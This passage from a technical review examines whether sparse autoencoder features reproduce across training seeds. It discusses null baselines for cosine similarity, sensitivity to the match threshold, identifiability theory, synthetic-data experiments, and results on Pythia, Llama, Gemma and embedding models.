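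Ratios to the null are hard to compare between models because the highest possible ratio is one divided by the null. That maximum is about 3.3 on the arithmetic model and more than 8 on Pythia-410M. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, Liu's SAEs converged to 4.3–4.7 times random, a higher ratio than the arithmetic model's 2.44 but a lower similarity. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and Liu's widest SAE had ten times as many features as the activations' effective rank, so at most about 10,000. The null for such an SAE is about 0.12, and even 4.7 times that is below 0.6, compared with 0.73 on the arithmetic model. Reporting the raw cosine and the null separately makes this calculation unnecessary.

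A score above the null also does not establish that the agreement comes from the model. When Liu used dead-neuron resampling, which restarts features that have stopped activating, the MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below the level of the runs without it. That peak was almost three times the random value and higher than the final score of the ordinary runs. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure. It could arise if the restart points idle features at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs that reconstruct the same inputs badly would then give many features nearly the same directions. Measuring agreement at several points in training can expose this artefact, but comparing with a random dictionary cannot, because a random dictionary has no such shared history.

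*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. For example, Paulo and Belrose's nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run is in eight of them, so one unusual run would affect all eight. Error bars calculated as if the 36 comparisons were independent would therefore be too narrow.

### Whether the exact cut matters

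The usual defence of a fixed threshold is that the similarities are bimodal, meaning that most pairs are either very similar or clearly different. Let $g(c)$ be the density of best-match cosines. Raising the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau+\delta$ lowers the matched fraction by about $g(\tau)\,\delta$, the share of features whose best-match cosine lies between the two values. If the threshold lies between the two peaks, where $g$ is close to zero, its exact position hardly matters.

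Suppose that half the features have a best match with cosine similarity 0.97, and the other half have a best match no higher than 0.25. The matched fraction is then 50% at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the best cosine similarities are instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the matched fraction is also 50% at the customary threshold of 0.7, but it is 62.5% at 0.65, 37.5% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9. The 50% figure reflects a real division between features only in the first case.

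The 2023 experiments on a small transformer came close to the first pattern. With 128-dimensional activations, the lower peak, near 0.3, almost matched the value for random directions in simulations, and the upper peak was near 1, so the exact threshold mattered little. The proportion of features in the upper group, however, depended heavily on dictionary width. More than 90% of features in a 256-feature dictionary had a close counterpart in a larger one, compared with less than 25% in a 4,096-feature dictionary.

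Paulo and Belrose also report two groups, hits and misses, and use this split to justify counting shared features. But the pairs on which their two matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, barely above the threshold of 0.7, which suggests that the groups are less cleanly separated. Either many of these pairs are close to 0.7, and slightly moving the threshold would change the result, or many are well below it, and agreement between the matchings is a poor sign of a hit.

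Bimodality makes the exact choice of threshold less important only when the quantity being thresholded is itself bimodal. Jedryszek and Crook find a strongly bimodal distribution in their test for live features, which compares a feature's own encoder and decoder directions, and conclude that the exact threshold makes little difference there. That result doesn't justify their 0.7 threshold for matches between runs.

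The same caution applies to Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance probabilities, the share of other runs in which a feature finds a match at 0.7. Most features in their main experiment reappear in nearly every run or in almost none. Applying a threshold in each run and then averaging over runs can produce this bimodal pattern even when the similarities are spread smoothly. Suppose features' typical best cosines are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, and each feature's cosine varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02. A feature that averages 0.75 would then pass in nearly every run, and one that averages 0.65 would pass in almost none. About 42% of the features would reappear in at least 95% of runs, another 42% in at most 5%, and the remaining 16% would lie in between.

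Training can also move a peak in the similarity distribution past the threshold. In Liu's arithmetic experiment, the average similarity rose from chance level to 0.73. If most features rose together, the matched fraction at 0.7 would stay near zero for a long time and then jump, even though the similarities changed gradually. A paper that reported only the matched fraction would seem to have found a sudden transition.

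A threshold sweep recomputes the matched fraction at a range of thresholds to test whether the choice of threshold matters. Gerasimov and colleagues ran one for several types of SAE on GPT-2. For every type, raising the threshold reduced the share of features that almost always reappeared and increased the share that almost never did. At every threshold, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which were nearly indistinguishable. Their comparison of SAE types therefore does not depend on the choice of 0.7, although the size of each group of features and the list of features in it do, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge.

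Which training method has the higher matched fraction can depend on the threshold. Suppose one method has 60% of its features matched at a cosine of 0.75, another has 50% matched at 0.95, and the remaining features in both are near chance. The first method leads by 60% to 50% at a threshold of 0.7 but trails by 0% to 50% at 0.9. A matched fraction reported at only one threshold would not show this reversal. Someone who wants directions that cover the same general area would prefer the first method, while someone who wants to reuse a particular feature would prefer the second.

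The full curve, with the matched fraction $F(\tau)$ plotted for every threshold from 0 to 1, contains both of the usual summaries. The matched fraction at 0.7 is one point on it. The mean matched cosine is the area under it, provided that no best cosine is negative:

$$\int_0^1 F(\tau)\,d\tau=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the best cosine of feature $i$. In the even pair of runs from the worked example, the curve stays at 100% up to 0.69 and then drops to zero. In the split pair, it falls to 75% as soon as the threshold leaves zero and stays there up to 0.92. The areas are equal and the shapes are completely different. A flat stretch around 0.7 shows that the customary cut is harmless, and a steep slope there shows that it is deciding the result. The curve for random dictionaries can go on the same axes. For Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs it would drop from nearly 100%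 to nearly zero around 0.15, if the directions spread evenly.

A paper with room for only a few numbers can report the matched fraction at several thresholds instead of the full curve. *Beyond SAEs* criticises earlier counts of duplicate features for depending on a single threshold, and uses 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead. The same four values would suit matches between runs. In the example of the two training methods, the matched fraction for the first is 60% at 0.6 and 0.7 and 0% at 0.8 and 0.9, while for the second it is 50% at all four thresholds.

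## Theory and synthetic data: when two runs should agree

We should expect two training runs to find the same features only if the activations and the training objective together determine a single set. Statisticians call this property identifiability. No SAE is strictly identifiable, because reordering or rescaling its features can leave the reconstruction unchanged, so the important question is whether the features are unique apart from their order and scale.

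Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. An SAE is statistically identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same decoder directions and feature activations, up to order and sign. It is structurally identifiable if it recovers the true features that generated its input activations. Researchers can test statistical identifiability on any model by retraining the SAE, but testing structural identifiability requires synthetic data.

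### A uniqueness theorem

Song and colleagues rest their theoretical case on a result from before SAEs came into use for interpretability. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions from a true dictionary of $m$ directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, the spark condition is

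$$Dz=Dz'\;\Longrightarrow\;z=z'\qquad\text{for all } z,z' \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

In words, two different sparse combinations never produce the same vector. Equivalently, any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Random directions meet this condition as long as $2k$ is no larger than the dimension of the space. Three directions in one plane violate it when $k$ is 2 or more, because one is a weighted sum of the other two.

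If the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the data contain enough different combinations, then any other dictionary $D'$ that reproduces the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes must satisfy

$$D'=DP\Lambda,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $\Lambda$ rescales them by non-zero factors. The codes then agree too, up to the same reordering and scaling.

The proof is short for $k=1$. Every data vector lies along one true direction, so the other dictionary must contain a direction on the same line. Two true directions cannot match the same direction in the other dictionary, because they are not parallel. For larger $k$, take many data vectors that all use the same $k$ true directions. The other dictionary has only finitely many $k$-element sets, so with enough vectors, at least $k$ of them must also use the same set there. The two sets then span the same subspace. These subspaces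 determine the individual directions. For $k=2$, for example, the plane through directions 1 and 2 meets the plane through directions 1 and 3 only along direction 1.

Because of this counting step, the theorem requires a lot of data. The main version uses a constructed "witness set" of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes. Another version uses randomly drawn codes and needs $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ of them, $k+1$ for each possible combination of features.

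### How far real SAEs are from the assumptions

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. The TopK rule makes the codes exactly $k$-sparse, and minimising the loss brings the reconstruction error towards zero. They derive the spark condition from a "round-trip" property, which means that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code. If some $2k$ decoder directions were linearly dependent, two different $k$-sparse codes would decode to the same vector, and the encoder could return only one of them. The round-trip property holds if the reconstruction error is exactly zero and every possible $k$-sparse code occurs for some training input.

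No finite dataset can meet that last requirement, because activations vary continuously. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can verify it and suggest diverse training data as an approximation. The error is not zero either. The main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. TopK limits how many features the SAE may use, but it doesn't make a language model's activations sums of $k$ directions.

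The data requirement is the furthest from being met. Song and colleagues' best TopK SAE on Pythia 160M has 16,384 features, with 20 active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens. With that many features and that many active, the version of the theorem with random codes needs about $10^{67}$ samples, and the witness set has about $10^{133}$ members. Both numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer expect the larger one can be reduced. Real SAEs may well have unique solutions with far less data, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

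Guarantees proved specifically for SAEs are narrow in other ways. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Cui and colleagues show that SAEs recover features under extreme sparsity if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Families of related features, such as the days of the week, would usually break that condition.

Even a unique dictionary doesn't guarantee unique activations. Suppose an SAE has features along two perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ and a third along $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. It can represent the input $a+b$ as one unit of each of the first two features or as $\sqrt2$ units of the third. Two SAEs with these three directions would have a decoder matched fraction of 100% but could activate different features on the same text. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist in general, whatever the reconstruction error.

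A classical safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every $k$-sparse $z$ and a small $\delta$. This means that any $k$ features are nearly perpendicular. Checking every combination is impossible for a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that arise from pairs of codes the SAE actually produces. They prove that activations are nearly unique under this weaker condition, given low reconstruction error, dense sampling and enough variety in which features occur together. One part of the variety requirement is that no two features always appear together.

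### Four conditions for convergence

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* replaces assumptions about the dictionary with assumptions about training. Its theorem compares an SAE trained on $N$ activations with another trained on a fixed random fraction of them. As $N$ grows, the encoder directions of the two SAEs become identical up to order, and so do the decoder directions, under four conditions:

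1. Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity rule and loss weights, and therefore have the same expected loss.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss, uniformly over all possible SAE parameters.
3. Training approaches the lowest loss attainable on its sample.
4. All SAEs that minimise the expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to one common reordering, and are clearly separated from SAEs with other directions.

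The theorem assumes identifiability as condition 4, so it cannot establish that real SAEs have it. It is more useful for diagnosing disagreement. If two runs differ only in their starting weights but end with different features, either at least one of them stopped short of the lowest loss, or several sets of features reach it.

The paper also derives that the encoder and decoder matchings will almost certainly coincide, given enough data, if the best one-to-one matching is unique by a clear margin. A second corollary is that coinciding matchings do not imply high cosines. A feature whose best partner has a cosine of 0.4, with every alternative below 0.1, will probably get the same partner from both matchings but fail a threshold of 0.7. In one of the paper's SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the matchings agreed for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% passed the threshold in both the encoder and the decoder.

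### Experiments with known features

Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and generated 50,000 vectors, each a sum of three of the directions with Gaussian coefficients. They trained SAEs with 16 features on these vectors, setting $k=3$ for the TopK version. They measured recovery with the PW-MCC formula, using the true dictionary in place of a second run. TopK SAEs scored 0.97, and standard SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty scored 0.63. Agreement among five TopK runs rose along with recovery during training and ended at a comparable value. By the theorem, a problem of this size with 50,000 random samples has a unique solution with a probability of at least 95%.

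The standard SAEs had recovered almost nothing, since their score of 0.63 barely differs from the roughly 0.6 that two unrelated sets of 16 directions would get. With so few dimensions, even a random direction's best match is close.

The task may also have been harder for the ReLU SAEs. About half of the Gaussian coefficients are negative, but ReLU activations never are. Representing both signs of 16 directions therefore takes 32 features, and these SAEs had 16. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof returns signed values. If their trained TopK SAEs did the same, part of the gap comes from how the SAEs handle signs rather than from the sparsity rule.

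*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a larger test without this complication. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time with positive coefficients. They gave four types of SAE the correct width and average number of active features. When all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as recovery. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) also recovered almost none. These three types still explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other SAEs failed because of their objective or optimisation.

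Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often features appeared, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in language models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Chance can't account for these matches, since the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions reaches a cosine of only about 0.4.

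The contrast between TopK and BatchTopK is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 threshold sweep by Gerasimov and colleagues, where the two were almost equally stable. Either the synthetic data exaggerate a difference that matters little on real activations, or two methods can be similarly stable but differ greatly in how well they find true features.

### Too many features, or too few

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so an SAE trained on one will rarely have the right width. Song and colleagues studied this mismatch with TopK SAEs on data in which eight true features were active at a time.

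| True features | SAE width | Arrangement of the true features | Recovery of the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | no clusters | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | no clusters | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 800 | 80 | 10 clusters | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 800 | 80 | 100 clusters | 0.746 | 0.665 |

With twice as many features as needed, each run recovered the true features almost completely, yet the runs agreed much less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, where several learned directions match the same true feature about equally well and different runs end up with different ones. The scoring also contributes, because the recovery score averages over the 80 best-matched features while the agreement score averages over all 160. If the useful half agreed at 0.90 and the surplus half at 0.64, the agreement score would be 0.77.

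Both scores fell when the SAEs had a tenth of the features needed. The gap between the scores is again partly an artefact of the number of candidate matches. The cluster experiments used 20-dimensional activations, where a random dictionary of 80 directions would score roughly 0.67 against 800 true features but only about 0.5 against another random dictionary of 80. The SAEs were therefore not far above chance on either measure.

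In the clustered versions, each input's features came from a single cluster. Increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 100 raised agreement between runs from 0.634 to 0.665 but left recovery of the true features unchanged.

Differences in frequency can produce both kinds of mismatch within one SAE. When clusters varied in frequency, the number of SAE features per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. A common cluster can therefore have too many SAE features while a rare one has too few, even if the SAE as a whole is too narrow.

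Song and colleagues also generated data from 400,000 true features with a very long tail. Rarely active SAE features agreed less between runs than frequently active ones. The relationship was weak at widths of 80 and 160 and became clearer at 1,000 and 10,000, where the SAE had room for more than the most common clusters. Song and colleagues found the same link between frequency and agreement in language models.

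### Features that share a plane or a curve

The spark condition suggests that runs should disagree most about features confined to a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built such a case, with a true dictionary of 80 random directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 directions confined to one plane. Any three of those 20 are linearly dependent, so the dictionary violates the spark condition. Each data vector was a plain sum of eight directions from the dictionary.

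TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unconfined features almost perfectly, and these features reappeared in nearly every run. The SAEs recovered the 20 confined features poorly, with a reappearance probability of about 0.25. But the runs still shared more structure in this group than the individual features suggested. The features learned for it spread over fewer dimensions than the others, and their subspaces overlapped across runs clearly more than random subspaces would.

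Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the instability to a free choice of directions within the shared subspace. Taken strictly, that explanation implies a much higher figure than 0.25. In a plane, a random direction has about a 25% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with a given feature. If the other run had 20 directions scattered around the same plane, more than 99% of features would have a match.

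Most of the learned features must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, or the runs must have placed very few distinct directions in it. Both are plausible, since three well-spaced directions with non-negative activations can reach every point in a plane. The SAE may have left the remaining features unused or used them for mixtures. An average of 0.25 could mean, for example, that five of the 20 features recurred in every run and the other 15 never recurred.

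TopK training had missed structure that another procedure could partly recover from the same data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted everything the SAE attributed to its other features. The remainder of each input should lie close to one of the 20 true directions. Clustering these remainders brought the unstable features much closer to those directions, although the method only works if the number of true features is known in advance. The experiment shows that low-dimensional structure is enough to cause instability, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

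Some concepts may have no true directions to find. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. An SAE can represent a manifold with a small fixed group of features that together span the space containing it, or it can tile the manifold, with each feature covering one stretch.

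On synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, TopK SAEs represented shapes with compact groups of features only when $k$ was near 4. With smaller $k$ they split the shapes into fragments, and with larger $k$ they spread each shape over many redundant features. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama also used many more features than a shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of these SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit, each active on every tenth year.

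Bhalla and colleagues suggest that features vary between seeds because many bases or tilings represent the same manifold equally well, so different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid features. To see how this would affect a matched fraction, suppose each run covers a circle with $n$ evenly spaced features, and the second run's features fall exactly halfway between those of the first. The cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run is then $\cos(180^\circ/n)$. With three features per run, the cosine is 0.5, and nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. With seven, it is just over 0.90, and everything matches even at a threshold of 0.9. The concept is equally real in both cases, and the circle favours no particular direction in either.

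### Is agreement a proxy for truth?

Runs can agree on a feature that is not one of the true features, just as they can disagree about true ones, as they did with excess width and with the features in a plane. Suppose the true features $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and always occur together with equal strength. The data then contain only their sum, and every run can learn a single feature along $a+b$. The runs agree perfectly, but the learned feature has a cosine of only 0.71 with either true one. The variety requirement of Nelson and colleagues excludes this situation.

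Song and colleagues call PW-MCC a "justifiable proxy" for recovery of the true features when those features are unknown, and a practical lower bound on that recovery. They argue this because PW-MCC and recovery rose together during training, and PW-MCC stayed below recovery when the widths did not match. They infer that an SAE with low PW-MCC is unlikely to have found a well-defined set of true features.

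Part of this argument holds. If two SAEs of the correct width each contain every true feature at a cosine of at least $c$, the corresponding features of the two runs must have a cosine of at least $2c^2-1$ with each other. For $c=0.97$ that is 0.88, so much lower agreement would mean that at least one run had not recovered every true feature that closely. Nelson and colleagues make the same inference, writing that poor agreement between runs necessarily means poor recovery of the truth. The inference fails when the SAEs are too wide, because both runs can then contain all the true features plus surplus ones that differ. In one case agreement was 0.77 although recovery was 0.95, and for a language model nobody can tell whether the SAE is too wide.

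The argument from high agreement to truth is even weaker. The example of $a$ and $b$ is a counterexample to the lower bound, and in the cluster experiment agreement rose while recovery didn't change. Song and colleagues warn that an SAE with too few active features may combine high agreement with poor reconstruction, because every run finds the same incomplete set. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features either, since SAEs explained 71% of the variance with 7–9% of them. All of Song and colleagues' synthetic data were sparse sums of fixed directions, so the experiments don't test how the proxy behaves when a concept lies along a curve.

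Averages over a whole dictionary also do not show whether the features that agree between runs are the ones that match the truth. To check this in their excess-width experiment, Song and colleagues calculated what share of the features matched to the truth in one run were also among the 80 that agreed best with another run. The share grew during training but did not reach 100%, so some of the features that agreed best were not matched to the truth.

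## Experiments that retrain with a few seeds

Most researchers who test reproducibility on language models train only two or three SAEs, because each run takes a lot of compute. The two best-known results seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared 42% of their features, while Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on a version of the same small language model. The two teams also disagree about which type of SAE is more reproducible.

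### Same data, different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, the part of the transformer layer that processes each token separately. They trained every SAE on the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. Under their strict rule, which tests both the encoder and the decoder, the first two runs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 features shared 30%.

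Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Pythia with seven more seeds, for a total of nine, and counted the features in each SAE that had no counterpart in any of the other eight. About 35% had none, compared with 58% when there was only one other SAE to search. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only 1.3% would have remained unmatched after eight comparisons, so features must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The 65% with at least one counterpart account for all the matches. If the other pairs of runs resembled the first, these features matched in about two-thirds of the comparisons on average.

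The share of unmatched features fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, so they infer that some features would remain unmatched however many seeds were added. Nine runs are too few to establish this, because a feature that appears in one run out of 50 would go unmatched in all eight comparisons 85% of the time, and would then look the same as a feature that never reappears.

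Rarity explains some of the failures. Paulo and Belrose counted how often each feature was active in 10 million tokens. The most active features had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the least active had none. Between these extremes, the number of counterparts did not rise steadily with activity, and many unmatched features were active more often than the average feature with eight counterparts.

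Other unmatched features, like the Supreme Court one, also had good explanations. Across two of the runs, the average detection score was 0.72, and half the features scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One run had a feature for definite articles and other common words in legal language, with a score of 0.91. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to it. That feature's description, about punctuation and short connecting words, was vaguer and scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses a number of interpretable features.

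A high score shows that a feature is active on a recognisable kind of text. The other run may cover the same text with several features, none of them close to the original, and one-to-one matching cannot distinguish this from real absence. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this possibility on Pythia 70M by rewriting each feature of one run as a weighted sum of up to 32 features of another. Li then checked how well these sums reproduced a map of how features at one layer influence features at the next. They reproduced 57% of the map, measured by squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one partners, and did better than sums of randomly chosen features on every pair of runs. Much of what looks missing in a one-to-one comparison may therefore be spread over several features.

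Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings one at a time. The overlap between seeds fell with more features per SAE and with a larger $k$, the number of features active on each token, and rose with longer training. It was similar across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and the small model SmolLM, but not in Pythia, SAEs on feedforward blocks overlapped more across seeds than SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to.

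Agreement between seeds rose with longer training, which Paulo and Belrose took as evidence against feature absorption, one suspected cause of the disagreement. In absorption, a general feature, such as one for words starting with L, stays inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. Earlier work had found that absorption increases with longer training, so if it were the main cause, agreement should have fallen.

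### How 0.80 and 42% fit together

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia 160M, using the version of the model trained on deduplicated text. They trained on 500 million tokens with three seeds. For each of seven SAE types, they tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest final PW-MCC, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors matched one-to-one. The best TopK setting scored 0.82.

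Agreement depended on how often features were active. In the table, the frequency of a pair is the lower of its two features' frequencies.

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

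The trend is clear, but frequency poorly predicts the cosine of any individual feature. In the band with 10,013 pairs, a feature one standard deviation below the mean has a cosine of only 0.63. The two end bands together contain only 160 pairs, about 1% of the dictionary, so the contrast between 0.51 and 0.96 is based on very few features.

Song and colleagues also tested whether similar directions have similar meanings. They generated an explanation for every feature and had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how alike the explanations in a matched pair were. Each rating in the table is an average over 20 pairs.

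| Cosine of the pair | Matched pairs | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The rating doubles between the last two rows, so a high cosine is associated with a shared meaning. But the last row contains 83% of all pairs and covers every commonly used threshold, so we can't tell from these data whether a match at 0.7 is as good as one at 0.9.

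An average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with a matched fraction of 42%. For example, if 42% of features had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69, the average would be 0.80, but only 42% would pass a threshold of 0.7. The strict rule also requires agreement in the encoder, which PW-MCC does not measure.

The different measures are only part of the answer, because the runs also agreed to different degrees. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average cosine was only 0.72 even where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, so the overall average must be lower. Song and colleagues' average of 0.82 is clearly higher. Comparing matched fractions is less precise. For Song and colleagues, the decoder-only fraction matched at 0.7 must be at least 54%, given their average, and at most 83%, given their table of explanations. That range is above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the encoder condition could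 account for some of the gap.

Several differences between the experiments could have raised agreement in Song and colleagues' runs. Their SAEs had half as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that narrower SAEs agree more. The layers and the type of activation also differed. The amount of training is harder to compare, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens but made half as many weight updates. They made about 122,000 updates with batches of about 65,600 tokens, while Song and colleagues made about 244,000 with batches of 2,048.

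Song and colleagues kept the setting with the highest PW-MCC, so they measured how consistent an SAE can be when it is tuned for consistency. On Pythia, the best setting for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs was $k=20$. This was the smallest value they tried, so an even smaller $k$ might have scored higher. Reconstruction generally gets worse as $k$ shrinks, which means that choosing settings by agreement alone can favour SAEs that leave out more of the activations. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, the best TopK setting was $k=80$, which was neither the smallest nor the largest value they tried.

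### Width

Earlier results on GPT-2 showed much more agreement between seeds than either of these. According to Paulo and Belrose, a 2024 paper by Braun and others and a 2025 paper by Leask and others found that SAEs trained with two different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Both papers used ReLU SAEs with fewer features than Paulo and Belrose's TopK SAEs, so width and SAE type could each explain some of the difference.

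Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report figures for one type of SAE, TopK, at three widths. They used Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that represents a whole text as one vector of 3,072 numbers, and trained a second SAE with a different seed at each width.

| Width | Active features, $k$ | Features matched in the other run | Matched fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
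| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Their matching rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's. They treat every pair of decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.7 as a possible match, then find the largest set of one-to-one pairs, with no condition on the encoder. Their higher matched fraction at 32,768 features (54.5%, against Paulo and Belrose's 42%) therefore doesn't show that the embedding model's features are more reproducible.

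The fall from 87.0% to 54.5% can't be attributed to width alone, because $k$ also doubled at the largest width, although Paulo and Belrose found that width lowers overlap when nothing else changes. Peng and colleagues also compared these SAEs with others of the same width and $k=128$. The matched fraction was 72.0% at 4,096 features, where $k$ differed by a factor of four, and 50.3% at 32,768, where $k$ differed by a factor of two. At the largest width, retraining with a different $k$ gave a matched fraction only about four percentage points lower than retraining with another seed at the same $k$.

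The matched fraction falls with width, but the number of matched features rises. Widening the SAE from 4,096 to 32,768 features adds 28,672 features and 14,292 matches, so about half of the added capacity went to features that the other run also found. Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Peng and colleagues see a growing set of common features with a longer tail of rarer ones. The figures in the table fit both descriptions. The fraction is more useful for judging whether a typical feature is reproducible, and the count for collecting reproducible features.

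Comparisons between widths further support Peng and colleagues' account. Of the features in their 4,096-feature SAE, 72.6% had a match in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. Repeating the test with the SAE from the other seed gave 72.7%. These comparisons are a harder test than a change of seed because they changed the width and, in most cases, $k$ as well.

They also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across collections. At most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) matched, and typically only about 1% did. But principal components are a weak baseline, because each depends on the ones before it and small changes in the data can rotate components that explain similar amounts of variance.

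### Amount of training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measures how much text an SAE needs before its features stabilize. It uses the strict rule to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" is the share of features for which the encoder and decoder matchings agree, regardless of cosine similarity. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the predictions are as bad as when the activations are set to zero. The last column averages over several SAE configurations.

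| SAE type | Tokens | Same partner | Shared at 0.7 | Loss recovered, shortfall from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 0.007 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 0.002 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 0.002 |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 0.005 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 0.002 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 0.002 |

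With BatchTopK, reconstruction was almost as good at 5 million tokens as at 500 million, but at 5 million hardly any features were shared between seeds. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, the shortfall in reconstruction stayed the same to three decimal places, while the shared fraction rose by 12 percentage points. As in Liu's arithmetic experiment, agreement kept rising after reconstruction had levelled off.

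Interpretability scores were not a reliable warning either, because they rose with more data in some configurations and fell in others. For one BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, the score fell from 0.854 with 5 million tokens to 0.838 with 500 million.

The steep rise in shared features also depends on the match threshold. For BatchTopK on Qwen3 8B at 50 million tokens, 18.2% of features passed at a threshold of 0.7 and 72.8% passed at 0.3, so many features had recognisable counterparts that fell short of the usual 0.7.

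It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from more data rather than longer training. The study reports a fixed number of optimisation steps across budgets, but also states that each selected activation is used only once. With batches of 2,048, using each activation once allows about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. If the smaller runs did make fewer updates, some of the gain could come from longer training. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises agreement, so the two effects need separate tests.

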